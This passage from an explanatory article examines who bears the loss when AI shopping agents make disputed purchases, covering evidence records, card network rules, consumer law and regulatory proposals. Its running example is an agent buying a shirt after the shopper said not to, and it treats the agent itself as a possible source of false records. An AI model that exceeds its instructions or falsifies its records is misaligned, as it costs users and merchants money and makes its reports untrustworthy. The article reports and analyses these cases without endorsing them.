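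- At 2:03, the shopper wrote, "OK, buy it." The purchase was authorized, and the shopper's denial is false.
- The phone's copy stops at 2:02. The shopper may have changed the instruction in the next two minutes, so what they finally wanted cannot be determined. The mandates still support the store.

### Which records expose which forgers

The table shows whether each kind of record would help an investigator expose a false claim. The ratings hold if the access token is an ordinary standing one and the principal's own key signed the mandate. A witnessed log is the provider's log with checkpoints held by outsiders. The ratings in the last column also require that the independent record covers the disputed event and that its keeper is honest.

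| Who lies or forges | Checkbox log | Consent certificate | Access token | Signed mandate | Witnessed log | Mandate and independent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with stolen details | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Principal who falsely denies a grant | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Intermediary who sells or relays consent | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
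| Agent provider | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Merchant | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The agent itself | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Although a third party writes it, a consent certificate does little to expose an outsider posing as someone else, because it can't show who was typing. It is more useful for catching an intermediary that attaches a genuine certificate to the wrong lead, but it doesn't help catch one that enters stolen names into a real form.

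The access token can't guard against a dishonest store because, in ordinary OAuth, the store issues the token. The store could issue one for an approval that never happened, and its own server would confirm that the token was valid. Few stores would risk this to sell a shirt, but the token provides little evidence beyond the store's own claim that the purchase was approved.

A witnessed log makes later rewriting detectable, which gives some protection against the provider, but it also preserves any false entry that the agent's software originally wrote.

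The signed mandate works well against intermediaries because only the agent it names can use it. Its rating against the provider is lower because the provider can draft misleading limits or delete the conversation. If the provider's key signs the mandate instead, that rating falls to "No", and the rating against a principal who lies falls to "Partly".

The table covers forged and false records, so it leaves out a seller who steers an agent with a false product description.

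### Who bears the loss now

At present, the payment method and the wording of the complaint can matter more than the evidence of what the shopper authorized.

Visa has the most explicit rule on agents. Its October 24, 2026, rules make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) by Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants. TinyFish quotes the rule as treating the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

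Visa's rules also require the provider to get the cardholder's consent, put an expiry date on the instructions and buy only within the cardholder's criteria. So an agent that buys something after being told not to breaks the rules, yet on a literal reading the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa hasn't explained how a bank should weigh this in a particular case, and its rules don't create a separate dispute procedure. A card network's rules can't remove cardholders' statutory rights.

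Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, which compared the two networks in the spring of 2026. Mastercard deals with agents through separate programs. TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases and no standard field for a mandate in either network's public guides, so even a merchant with a perfect mandate has to attach it to a form designed for other purposes.

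In practice, the loss on a disputed card purchase usually starts with the merchant. Chargeflow explains how the complaint can move it:

| What the cardholder says | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| "I never authorized this", after a purchase through a card network's agent program with a verified agent and a tokenized card | The bank that issued the card |
| "I never authorized this", after an agent typed ordinary card details into a checkout page | The merchant |
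| "The agent bought the wrong thing" | The merchant, unless it shows that the order matched the mandate and the listing |

Merchants also have to watch their dispute rates. In the United States, Visa's monitoring program generally applies to a merchant whose fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online card sales and number at least 1,500 a month. In an invented example from Chargeflow, a store's customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders. If agents place 20% of all orders and customers dispute 6% of the agents' orders, the overall rate rises to 1.68%. A small shop would stay below the 1,500 minimum but would still lose the money from disputed orders.

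A shopper who paid with an American credit card has another ground for dispute. Goodwin points out that federal law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods they did not accept, even if the agent had apparent authority. The shopper could return the shirt unworn and dispute the charge on this basis. Goodwin also warns that people who simply dislike what an agent chose have a reason to claim non-acceptance too. Regulation E gives debit card users much less protection.

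Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies to wire transfers and business payment orders. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A company whose agent wires $40,000 to the wrong account could lose the money even if it has a complete record of its instructions to the agent.

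Users can have even less recourse when an agent pays in stablecoins. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website instantly. The protocol has no chargebacks, so even a user who proves that the agent broke its instructions has no standard way to reverse the payment.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered agents. The company's *The next generation of commerce* describes a future service that would cover the full charge and other reasonable costs, under several conditions. The agent must send American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder approved, and the cardholder must first try to return the goods. The company may refuse claims based on subjective requests, such as for the "best" product.

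These terms might not cover the shirt dispute. The shopper never intended a purchase, so the agent may have had no approved intent to send. A cardholder who asked for a blue shirt and got a red one might have a better claim than one who never asked for a shirt.

OpenAI avoids some of these disputes by requiring a fingerprint, face scan or similar check for every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on November 13. Under its terms, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to, according to Chargeflow. OpenAI plans to add purchases that users approve in advance, which will make the user's instruction more important in a dispute.

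Regulators have so far offered mostly warnings and proposals. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that businesses using agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He also said that audit trails show what really happened, but opposed new laws for agents at this stage, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). These were remarks at an event, not a ruling. As of mid-November, Chargeflow had found no guidance on agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation E.

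The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11. Under Article 26, consumers could choose whether an agent must confirm every contract, some, or none. An agent provider that earns money for proposing a deal would have to disclose this and get confirmation. The proposal doesn't allocate chargeback losses, but a record of the consumer's chosen setting would be useful evidence. The UK Treasury has consulted on who should pay when agents make payments, and had not published its response by November 16.

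### Who should bear it

Fraud and risk leaders disagree about who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. In a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium, 39% chose the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank, according to Digital Transactions (2026).

Visa's approach places the loss on the user, who picks the agent and writes the instructions. The outcome is predictable, so a merchant that ships an order in good faith can expect to be paid. The approach also discourages people from blaming an agent for purchases they regret. But a user can't inspect or repair the model, and "don't buy it" is about as clear as an instruction can be. A user who gave that instruction and still bears the loss has no practical way to prevent another, except to stop using the agent.

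Speakers at the November banking conference discussed how banks can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney argued there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider has the user's instructions and can block checkout when the user has asked only for a search.

This is harder to apply when the request is vague. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a $5,000 family vacation. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. If the family gave the dates, the wrong weekend looks like the provider's error, but the hotel may not be if nobody mentioned the beach. A provider that had to refund every disappointing hotel would raise its prices or ask for approval so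 often that the agent became useless.

Leaving the loss with the merchant is convenient because it has the money and can often take back the goods. A merchant can also refuse an order that lacks a mandate or exceeds one, but it can't follow an instruction it never received. Goodwin notes that large merchants can pass the risk to agent platforms by contract, while smaller ones often lack the bargaining power. The default therefore puts more of the loss on small merchants, which are least able to change how agents work.

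Like Calabresi, Wagman suggests asking which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and wants the answer settled in advance. In the shirt case, that party is the provider. If the store had received a signed ban on buying and ignored it, the store should pay. If the user had approved any hotel under a certain price and then disliked the agent's choice, the user should pay. Wagman doubts that the companies writing the payment protocols will agree on such rules themselves, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.
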